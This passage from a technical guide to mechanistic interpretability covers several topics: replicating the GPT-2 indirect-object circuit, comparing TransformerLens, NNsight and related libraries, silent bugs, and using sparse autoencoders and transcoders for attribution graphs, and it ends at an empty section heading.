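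The explanation has gaps. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Two more heads, 10.7 and 11.10, consistently make the correct answer less likely, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong. In the hardest test, they searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set left a gap of 3.09 between the two, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit is probably missing something important. They also barely studied the MLPs.

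### What one person can repeat in an afternoon

One person can find the main attention heads in an afternoon. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* does so in a single notebook that openly trades rigour for speed. It uses four sentence templates, each in two versions with the names swapped. The average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones.

The notebook splits the logit difference into contributions from each of the model's 144 attention heads. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 contribute most in favour of the correct name, and 10.7 and 11.10 most against it, which matches the original study. Patching then shows information moving at layers 7 and 8, as the study also found.

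Calculating each head's contribution covers only direct effects on the output, and patching shows which parts matter but not how they connect. Tracing the connections requires path patching, which takes more time. TransformerLens's recommended tutorials include a path patching exercise from ARENA, a course with worked solutions.

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues built Murano, a framework for running interpretability experiments, and tested it by replicating findings about this circuit (*MURANO*, 2026). They replaced each head's output at the last token with its output from a corrupted prompt. The three name movers caused the three largest drops in the logit difference, and the two opposing heads caused the two largest rises. This suggests that these heads' effects are the easiest findings to reproduce.

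They had less success with the heads that steer the name movers. Patching these heads' influence on the name movers' attention lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs for 9.9 and by 22.8% for 10.0, but raised it by 4.9% for 9.6. When they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. The backup heads that Wang and colleagues discovered may explain why it didn't fall.

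Anyone repeating the study should also check which score each source uses. For its sweep over the heads, *MURANO* reports the change in logit difference as a percentage of the clean value. If the clean logit difference is 3.55 and the corrupted one is −3.55, a patch that brings the difference to zero scores −100% on that scale and 0.5 on the normalised one.

### Reimplementing a model or wrapping it

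Most people get open models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts them and maintains Transformers, the standard library for running them. That library has separate code for each architecture, so an interpretability tool can either rewrite the model in a consistent form or attach hooks to the original.

TransformerLens 1 and 2 used a single transformer implementation, and someone had to work out how to reproduce each new architecture in it. Users could then run an experiment written for GPT-2 on another supported model by changing the model's name. But reproducing each architecture took a lot of work, and any difference between the copy and the original could cause errors. Larson (2026), who had become the library's main maintainer that February, writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support lagged behind the field and that requests for particular models kept piling up.

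Version 3, released in April 2026, wraps Hugging Face's own code. An adapter for each architecture records which parts of that code correspond to the attention, the MLP and so on, and puts the standard hook points around them. Version 3 started with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and DeepSeek, up from roughly two dozen model families when version 2 came out. Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude to draft new adapters.

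Version 3 dropped the option for spreading a model over several graphics cards, and Larson was still working out a replacement when it was released. The old way of loading models still works, but the maintainers plan to remove it in the next major version, so published notebooks that rely on it will eventually stop running unless people record which version they used.

NNsight wrapped existing models from the start. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) shows an experiment that sets three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to a fixed value. The model then completes "The truth is the" with something like "lie". The intervention takes six lines of code with ordinary PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight.

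With NNsight, the user writes the experiment inside a block of Python code. NNsight turns the block into a plan and carries it out together with the model's own computation when the block ends, instead of running each line as Python reaches it. This may confuse newcomers, because values inside the block don't exist until it ends, and the user has to mark any result worth keeping. But because the plan is separate from the model, NNsight can also send it to a remote machine that hosts a much larger model.

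NNsight works with almost any PyTorch model, but users have to use each model's own names for its parts. For example, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) is a thin wrapper around NNsight that gives these parts the same names in more than 50 model variants. It runs the original model code, so its results match Hugging Face's.

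Murano is built on nnterp and NNsight. It treats an experiment as a series of steps, such as loading a model, recording activations, patching and scoring, and passes the results from one to the next. The sweep over GPT-2's heads takes 17 statements in Murano and 35 in NNsight. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that these counts don't measure whether people find Murano easier to use.

| Tool | Code that runs the model | Names for its parts | Main drawback |
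|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 1 and 2 | The library's own rewrite | Same for every model | Late support, and copies that can differ from the original |
| TransformerLens 3 | Hugging Face's, through an adapter | Same for every model | Needs an adapter for each architecture |
| NNsight | The original | Whatever the original uses | Names differ, and an update can break code |
| nnterp | The original, through NNsight | Same for every supported model | Standard names covered fewer points inside a layer at release |
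| Murano | The original, through nnterp and NNsight | One address format | Depends on both libraries beneath it |

TransformerLens is probably the best tool for a beginner to start with, mainly because so many tutorials use it. NNsight makes more sense for an unusual architecture, or for a project that may later move to a model too large for one GPU. For a small project on a common model, the choice matters less than checking that the tool returns the right numbers.

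### Errors that give no warning

Mistakes that produce a plausible chart are more dangerous than mistakes that cause a crash, because they are easier to miss. Several of them come from the way a library loads a model.

By default, the first two versions of TransformerLens changed a model's weights when loading it. Transformers rescale the residual stream every time a layer reads from it. The library folded the learned part of that rescaling into the next layer's weights and centred other weights so that their outputs averaged zero. These changes leave the model's predictions the same but alter many of its activations, so comparing predictions would not reveal that two people were studying different activations. A probe trained on activations from the original weights may not work properly on those from the modified weights, and vice versa.

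Version 3 of TransformerLens does not modify the model's weights by default, so an old script can produce different activations after an update. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` restores the old behaviour, according to the migration guide. Both settings are valid, but researchers should report which one they used.

Folding can also make a general preference look like part of a circuit. In GPT-2 small, it produces a fixed bonus for each token, 2.90 for "John" and 1.60 for "Mary". Other things being equal, this difference makes "John" about 3.7 times as likely as "Mary", and it is roughly a third the size of the effect that Wang and colleagues studied. Someone who tested only sentences with the answer "John" would overestimate the circuit.

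Names can change even within one library. TransformerLens 3 renamed the start of the first layer from `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` to `blocks.0.hook_in`, though the old name still works for now. Changes to the underlying code are harder to notice. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, layers in Qwen and Llama models began to return an activation directly instead of as the first item in a bundle. Code that selected the first item had returned the activations for every text in the batch, but after the change it returned only those for the first text. According to Dumas, the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

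nnterp caught the problem on the first day because it tests each model on loading. It checks that activations have the expected shape, that attention proportions add up to one, and that interventions actually change the output. Dumas describes these as sanity checks that can still miss subtle bugs.

Leftover hooks are another common mistake. In TransformerLens, a hook stays on the model until something removes it. The usual command for a patched run removes its hooks at the end, but if the run crashes halfway, they can remain and alter every later run, including the baseline. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* tells readers to call `reset_hooks()` every time they add a hook by hand.

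Patching can also fail because of how the prompts are tokenized. If one name is a single token and another is two tokens, the positions no longer line up, and a patch overwrites the wrong word. The demonstration notebooks avoid this by using only single-token names and sentences of equal length.

Even careful users depend on the library being correct. Before releasing interp-engine in August 2026, Neuronpedia compared its outputs on more than 50 models with those of Hugging Face's library and other interpretability tools. Lin reports that the comparison revealed multiple incorrect outputs in other tools, which Neuronpedia helped fix. The announcement doesn't list the tools or the errors, so researchers can't use it to determine whether an older result is affected. The validation scripts are public, though, so researchers can rerun them.

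A few quick tests catch many of these problems. With no hooks attached, the model's predictions should match those from Hugging Face's own code. Patching a run with its own activations should change nothing and give a score of 0. Replacing the residual stream at every position in one layer with the clean version should give a score of 1, because everything after that layer then receives the same input as in the clean run. If any of these tests fails, the fault is almost certainly in the code.

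## Using sparse autoencoders that others have trained

Patching can show that an activation matters at a given layer and word, but it doesn't show which concepts the activation contains. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out, because an SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Training a full set of SAEs for one model takes a laboratory's computing resources, so most people working alone download sets that others have trained.

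### Superposition

In Gemma 2 2B, each activation in the residual stream is a list of 2,304 numbers. A space with 2,304 dimensions has room for only that many directions at right angles to one another, and a language model probably has to represent many more concepts than that. Superposition is the idea that the model uses directions that are nearly at right angles, which causes some interference between them.

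For example, suppose a plane holds three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative values gives the right answer. If the first two concepts are both present at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both look half as strong as they are. The scheme works well only if few concepts are present at once.

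Most text seems to involve only a few of the many concepts a model can represent. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a post for general readers, points out that relativity matters to a question about Einstein but rarely to a text about omelettes, where eggs matter.

More dimensions also reduce the interference. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) packed 16,384 random directions into 768 dimensions. Each direction's cosine similarity with its nearest neighbour averaged about 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. They estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have a similar overlap if it held a billion features.

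Superposition would explain why some neurons respond to unrelated concepts, but *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still describes it as a hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and the decoder uses those strengths to rebuild the activation:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

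x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The table gives the sizes for one of the smaller SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 2B.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| x | The activation from the language model | 2,304 numbers |
| W_enc | The encoder's learned weights | 16,384 × 2,304 |
| b_enc | An offset for each feature | 16,384 |
| σ | A function that sets most of the strengths to zero | |
| f | The strength of each feature | 16,384 |
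| W_dec | The decoder's learned weights, whose column d_i is the direction of feature i | 2,304 × 16,384 |
| b_dec | An offset for the rebuilt activation | 2,304 |
| x̂ | The rebuilt activation | 2,304 |

There are two common choices for σ. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, θ. If z is a feature's value before this step, then:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

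TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Plain TopK therefore allows the same number of active features for every token, while JumpReLU lets that number vary.

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and thresholds to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × L0

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. L0 is the number of active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. TopK doesn't need the second term, because k already fixes the number of active features. Early SAEs penalised the total strength of the features instead of their number, which also weakened features that should have been active.

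SAEs are trained without a list of concepts to find. Researchers hope that the most efficient way to reconstruct activations from a few directions is to use the directions the model itself uses. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) call the learned directions "latents" because they may not match the model's own concepts. Most people use "features" for both the learned directions and the model's concepts.

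The reconstruction is never perfect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text. One used an average of 38 features per token and left 22.6% of the variance in the activations unexplained, while the other used 76 and left 18.6% unexplained.

### What it costs to train them

One residual-stream activation of Gemma 2 2B consists of 2,304 numbers, which take about 4.6 KB at 2 bytes each. Storing the activations for a billion tokens takes 4.6 TB for one layer and about 120 TB for all 26. Google DeepMind used 4 bytes per number and trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. For the larger Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer took about 100 TiB. Running the model again for every SAE would have avoided this storage, but Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations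 for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

In total, they saved about 20 PiB of activations and used more than 20% of the computing it took to train GPT-3. OpenAI put GPT-3's training at about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. An H100 running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need roughly 44,000 hours to do a fifth of that, which would cost about $150,000 at the median rental price given earlier. This estimate is rough because Google used its own chips, and it leaves out storage and staff.

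Google DeepMind released a second set for Gemma 3 on December 19, 2025.

| | Gemma Scope (July 2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and three layers of 27B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | Three layers of 9B | All five sizes |
| Places in each layer | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | The same |
| Features per SAE | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 16,000 to 1 million |
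| Transcoders (relatives of SAEs that imitate an MLP) | One set, for 2B | Every layer of every model |
| Tools that span several layers | None | For every model |
| Data stored | About 20 PiB | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | More than 1 trillion |

The figures for the second set come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) and the technical paper of the same name by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025). Both sets have a CC-BY licence, so anyone can reuse them if they give credit.

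Training a single SAE on a small model is much cheaper. For an SAE with 16,384 features trained on 500 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, running the model takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, and training the SAE adds less than a tenth of that. An H100 at 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about four hours, for $13. Real runs lose time moving data and often need repeating, so a day of rental, or about $80, is a safer budget. The activations don't need to be stored, because the SAE can train on each batch as the model produces it.

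A first attempt at training an SAE can be short. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) saved SAEs at several points during training on 500 million tokens and found that many quality measures had made most of their gains by 50 million. They warn that the slow improvement afterwards may matter more than it appears to from the numbers, especially for larger SAEs.

Small teams do train their own SAEs. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) describes SAEs for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B trained on a public dataset with a library's default settings. But a full suite for Gemma 2 2B, with one SAE for each of the three places in all 26 layers, would cost about $6,200 at $80 each. That would cover only one size and sparsity, and each SAE would be trained on an eighth of the text that DeepMind used for its smallest SAEs.

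### Suites for newer models

Besides Gemma Scope 2, the large suites from companies include *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team. It covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. Its SAEs apply only to the residual stream, and six of the seven models are base models, which have had no chat training.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills part of that gap with SAEs for the chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. These SAEs also cover the attention and MLP outputs. The training text is a public dataset, so others can repeat the training, whereas the Gemma and Qwen laboratories used text they have not released.

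David Chanin has made sets of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Olmo 3 7B, so one person can now cover some recent models. But only the laboratory suites cover every layer of models with around 30 billion parameters. Someone studying several layers of a large model will probably have to use Gemma 3 or Qwen.

### A small study with released parts

Google DeepMind's post shows a feature that responds to idioms. It is active on "hot" in "hot cakes" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". Someone could investigate whether Gemma 2 2B uses a feature like this to complete "The new phones are selling like hot" with "cakes" by running the model and the SAE in a free online notebook. The model takes about 5 GB at 16 bits, and the SAE takes about 0.3 GB.

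In SAELens, `SAE.from_pretrained` loads an SAE by its release name and its ID within that release, such as `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`. The SAE accepts activations from TransformerLens, NNsight or ordinary PyTorch hooks, but they must come from the layer, and the point within it, that the SAE was trained on. If the library that loaded the model altered the model's weights, the activations may no longer fit the SAE. Comparing the unexplained variance on ordinary text with the published figure is a good way to catch this.

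`sae.encode` then returns 16,384 feature strengths for each token, usually with a few dozen above zero. The strongest features are often active on all sorts of text, so it's better to compare two groups of prompts, such as idioms that stop at "hot" and literal sentences that stop at the same word. The features whose average strength differs most between the groups are the candidates.

Researchers should discard results for the first token. Its activation is often enormous, and Gemma Scope's training excluded start-of-text tokens. The Qwen team also removed activations with extreme values, which it found mostly on the first token, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* notes that the team did not publish the exact cut-off.

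The next step is to read a feature's dashboard, the page Neuronpedia has for each feature in the suites it hosts. The dashboard shows the texts on which the feature is most active and a label written by a language model that has read some of them. The labels are useful for searching but can be too vague. Neuronpedia's first labels for a model trained only on Python code included descriptions such as "snippets of code". *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that a labelling prompt written for Python gave more specific ones, such as "for loop and its iterable".

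It also helps to look at texts where the feature is only weakly active. A feature that looks like an idiom detector in its top twenty examples may respond weakly to any informal phrase.

A dashboard shows what a feature responds to, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, a hook can remove the feature at the last token:

x′ = x − f_i d_i

Here f_i is the strength of feature i on that token. This edit leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Beginners sometimes replace the whole activation with x̂ minus the feature. That deletes the unreconstructed part too, which can change the output more than removing the feature does.

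Steering adds a feature instead:

x′ = x + α d_i

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one suppresses it. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it's too large, the model produces nonsense. The highest strength shown on the feature's dashboard is a reasonable starting value for α.

The result could be the change in the logit difference between "cakes" and a literal continuation such as "water", averaged over fifty or so idioms with their own pairs of words. It means little without controls. At least three are cheap:

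- Subtract the same amount along the directions of twenty other features that are active on the same token. Any large change to an activation has some effect.
- Remove the idiom feature from literal sentences, where it should make little difference.
- Repeat the test without the SAE, using the average activation on idioms minus the average on literal sentences as the direction. If this works equally well, the SAE has supplied a label but no extra control.

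If removing the feature lowered the logit difference by 1.2, and removing each of the others lowered it by between 0 and 0.3, that would be good evidence that the model uses the feature. If the others ranged up to 1.1, the evidence would be very weak. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the model may compensate, as the backup heads did in GPT-2.

*Qwen-Scope* includes a practical example of the same method. A Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The Qwen team ranked the features by their strength on that answer and found a Chinese-language feature near the top. When they suppressed it, the model answered in English. The demonstration is convincing for that one answer. Showing that suppressing this feature is the right fix would require testing many such answers, suppressing other strong features for comparison, and trying simply asking for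 English.

### Features that split, absorb each other or change

The walkthrough assumes that a feature stands for one concept wherever it appears, which is often untrue. In a wider SAE, a broad feature may split into several narrow ones, so removing one of them removes only part of the concept. The number of features a concept seems to have depends partly on the SAE's size.

Absorption is harder to notice. Karvonen and colleagues explain it using pairs of concepts in which one implies the other, such as "pig" and "mammal". If an SAE has a separate feature for each, the word "pig" activates both, and the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the "pig" feature also contains the mammal direction, the SAE can rebuild the same activation with one feature, and the penalty is only λ. Training therefore favours a "mammal" feature that doesn't activate on "pig". Similarly, a feature for words that start with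 S might respond to 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone using it as a detector could easily overlook the gap, because its dashboard would show only the words that activate it.

SAEs can also be too small to give every concept its own direction, so training encourages them to mix concepts that often occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect this to affect all current SAEs, because language models probably have more features than any SAE has room for.

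Barez and colleagues also list features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when the SAE is retrained from a different random seed. An unstable feature may reflect the training run more than the language model. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs trained from extra seeds for one size and sparsity at four layers of each model. A user can check whether a feature in one of these SAEs is stable by looking for a feature with a closely matching direction in an SAE trained from another seed.

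Having an easily understood label doesn't prove that a feature is real either. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built SAEs in which either the feature directions or the activation patterns were held to random values. The random versions scored almost as well as trained ones:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| How well a label predicts when the feature is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
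| Classifying text using a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing a fact by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. In a second experiment, which used artificial data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

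### Simple methods that did as well or better

SAEs with these faults could still be useful, so several teams tested them on practical tasks. The most thorough test is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). They collected 113 classification tasks, such as spotting front-page headlines, and trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each SAE probe used only the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, that used the raw activations.

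They designed the comparison to match how a real user would choose a probe. For each task, they picked the probe that did best on validation data and measured it on separate test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe was picked on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to help when data was poor, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should overfit less. They tried training sets as small as two examples, class splits as uneven as 95 to 5, and data with up to half the labels flipped. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

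In the post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same team reports that they repeatedly found a promising result for SAEs, looked harder for a good simple method, and saw the SAEs' advantage disappear.

Google DeepMind had similar results on a task closer to safety. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether SAEs could detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to trick a model into complying. They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had not seen. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

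An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the familiar data and 0.999 on the new data. Probes that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data well. With about 20 features, they fitted the training data and generalised to similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The SAEs lost relevant information, which was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on the new data than one trained on the originals. Smith and colleagues also considered that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would work poorly. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

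The team did not think this result alone justified changing course. But other groups had also reported negative results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and to steer them. On steering, Wu and colleagues showed that simply prompting a model worked better than using SAE features. Few successes came with good comparisons, and those mostly involved simple concepts. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had probably put too much effort into it.

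For a solo researcher who has labelled examples of a behaviour, a linear probe is fairly clearly the better method to try first. It needs less compute than an SAE, takes minutes to train and usually works better.

### What better training has fixed

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the nested Russian dolls, are the most promising response to absorption. The SAE has to rebuild the activation several times, using only the first m features each time:

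loss = sum over m of ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the activation rebuilt from the first m features, where m might be 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000. This version uses TopK, so there is no λ. The first 1,000 features have to rebuild the activation reasonably well by themselves, which pushes broad concepts such as "mammal" to the start of the list. The "mammal" feature also has to respond to pigs, because the first 1,000 features may not include a "pig" feature.

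Karvonen and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench, a set of eight measures that they applied to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Most of their conclusions concern layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, but rebuilt activations slightly worse than some other designs. For the other designs, absorption grew clearly worse as the SAEs got larger.

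Some of that evidence has since weakened. Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench, audited six of the measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* Two of them, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR), remove a set of features and measure the effect on classifiers. Both failed badly, and at the largest setting they gave trained SAEs lower scores than untrained ones.

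TPP was also very noisy. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. At one common setting, the average TPP score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for us to tell them apart from a single run of each. The most reliable measure was a version of probing that uses the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, which required a difference of only 0.008.

TPP and SCR are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. The other three still support the design well, as does SynthSAEBench, which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, with correlations and hierarchies like "dog" and "animal". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs on these activations and checked how well each learned feature matched a true one. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score (which penalizes both false alarms and misses) of about 0.88.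 Logistic regression trained with labels reached 0.974.

That test was easy for SAEs in one respect, because every concept was a direction. Since none of the designs recovered the features perfectly, at least some of the trouble comes from how people build and train SAEs, which can be fixed. The benchmark also showed that a good reconstruction can mislead. A design called Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but matched the true features poorly, because it exploited the overlaps between directions.

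SynthSAEBench suits someone with little money. Training one SAE on it takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 and costs about a dollar at the median price, because there is no language model to run. An idea that works on the benchmark still has to be tested on real activations, since nobody knows how closely the artificial features resemble those in a language model.

### Finding what nobody has labelled

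A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find a concept that someone has already thought of. SAEs can find concepts that nobody was looking for, which is probably the best reason to use them.

Smith and colleagues used an SAE to find a flaw in their own data. One of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones was a feature for question marks, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. A probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They cleaned up the data before running the main comparison, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent result.

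Simple methods can sometimes do this too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws by reading the ordinary texts on which a linear probe gave its highest scores. This reduces the advantage of SAEs, but a probe still requires a labelled dataset. Someone who has only a folder of strange outputs, and doesn't know what they have in common, can run them through an SAE and read the labels of the features that stand out. Each label is then a hypothesis to test with other methods.

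Google DeepMind kept SAEs as a tool for this kind of exploration, and nine months after its negative results it released Gemma Scope 2. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges the earlier decision and says the team still hopes the suite will be useful to others. McDougall and colleagues write that they released it because other researchers had used the first Gemma Scope well and because a growing number of studies used SAEs and transcoders to trace computations across layers, which requires a trained SAE or transcoder at every layer. This time they used Matryoshka training and added penalties that eliminated features active on more than 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret.

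For finding or steering a trait, the announcement recommends downloading residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time. For tracing a computation, it recommends the transcoders, with about 16,000 features if computing power is limited.

McDougall and colleagues say they are more excited about using SAEs to debug strange behaviour than about new SAE designs. Their list of open problems includes explaining emergent misalignment, comparing SAE steering with ordinary steering vectors, and finding tasks where SAEs can compete fairly with simple methods. One person could attempt any of these on the smaller Gemma 3 models with the SAEs already available.

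## Tracing a computation and translating activations into text

A sparse autoencoder breaks down an activation at one point in a model into features. It doesn't show how the model computed that activation, and someone still has to work out what each feature means. Laboratories built tools to address both problems in their own models, then released versions for open models. Circuit tracing links features across layers into a diagram of the computation behind one answer. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use a second language model to describe an activation in words.

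### Transcoders and the replacement model

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but instead of rebuilding its input, it takes what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out. Only the first term of the loss changes:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ × L0

Here x is the MLP's input and ŷ is the predicted output. Each feature has an encoder direction, e_i, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, d_i, which it adds to the residual stream.

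Swapping every MLP for a transcoder while keeping the original attention heads gives a replacement model that only approximates the original. When Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025, its best replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts.

To study a single prompt, researchers correct the replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and rescaling factors, and hold these fixed in the replacement. At every layer and token, they add an error term that makes up the difference between the transcoder's output and the output it is meant to reproduce. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody knows what the error terms mean.

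Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to every later one. These transcoders produce shorter graphs, because a feature that persists over several layers appears only once, but they take more compute to train. Most transcoders available for open models cover one layer each.

### How features become a graph

Once the attention patterns and rescaling are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate. For two features at the same token:

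contribution of i to j = f_i × (d_i · e_j)

If feature i has a strength of 4 and the two directions have a dot product of 0.5, feature i adds 2 to feature j's value before the threshold. If the features are at different tokens, d_i first passes through the fixed attention heads that connect them. The contributions from all earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms, plus a constant offset, add up exactly to feature j's value before the threshold.

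An attribution graph draws these contributions as lines between the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The full graph is usually far too big to read. If each layer has 50 active features per token, a ten-token prompt in a 26-layer model has 13,000 active features.

Pruning keeps the nodes that matter most to the output, including those that act through several others. The program takes the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign, and scales the contributions entering each node so that they add up to one. If A is the matrix of these scaled values, then:

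total influence = A + A² + A³ + …

The matrix A covers direct effects, A² covers effects through one intermediate node, and so on. By default, the open library described below keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, then the lines that account for 98%. A person reads the texts that activate the remaining features and groups similar features under a label.

Because the graph comes from the replacement model, it is a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as predicted.

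### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic's best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Like the spider question, this prompt requires an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate a group of features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city. Both groups activate features that promote "Austin". A weaker line also runs directly from "Dallas" to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a remembered association between the two cities.

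The intervention supports the two-step account. Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with ones the model had used for California on a similar prompt, and the model then answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Substituting features for China produced "Beijing".

This test provides stronger evidence than a "Texas" label on a dashboard. It shows that the features can control the answer, but it doesn't show that the graph is complete. Someone repeating it should also insert unrelated features at the same strength, as in the idiom experiment, to check that a large disturbance alone doesn't change the city.

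### Circuit tracing on open models

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote circuit-tracer, a free library for making these graphs, while they were fellows at Anthropic. It came out in May 2025 with transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It has since added support for Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and for the Gemma 3 family, the latter using transcoders from Gemma Scope 2. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced support for TopK transcoders, including a set trained by researchers at Meta.

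The library's tutorial repeats the Dallas example on Gemma 2 2B and runs in a free online notebook. People who don't want to write code can generate graphs on Neuronpedia. The supply of transcoders limits most solo researchers, since a graph needs one at every layer and few people can afford to train a full set for a large model.

The standard method also fixes the attention patterns, which leaves a large gap. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last word, but not why an attention head attended to "Dallas". For many behaviours, that is the interesting part. In the Mary and John circuit, for example, most of the explanation concerns where the heads attend.

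OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University, extended the method to replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs, using sparse features called low-rank sparse attention (LORSA). An attention score is the product of a query computed at one token and a key computed at another. The score can therefore be split into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token, and the pairs that contribute most suggest why the model attended from one token to the other.

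So far, Neuronpedia can generate these fuller graphs for only one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Lin and colleagues show the Dallas example as one of these graphs, with triangles for attention features and circles for transcoder features. Qwen3-1.7B is a good place to start studying attention, but a larger model would need its own LORSA features.

### What a graph leaves unexplained

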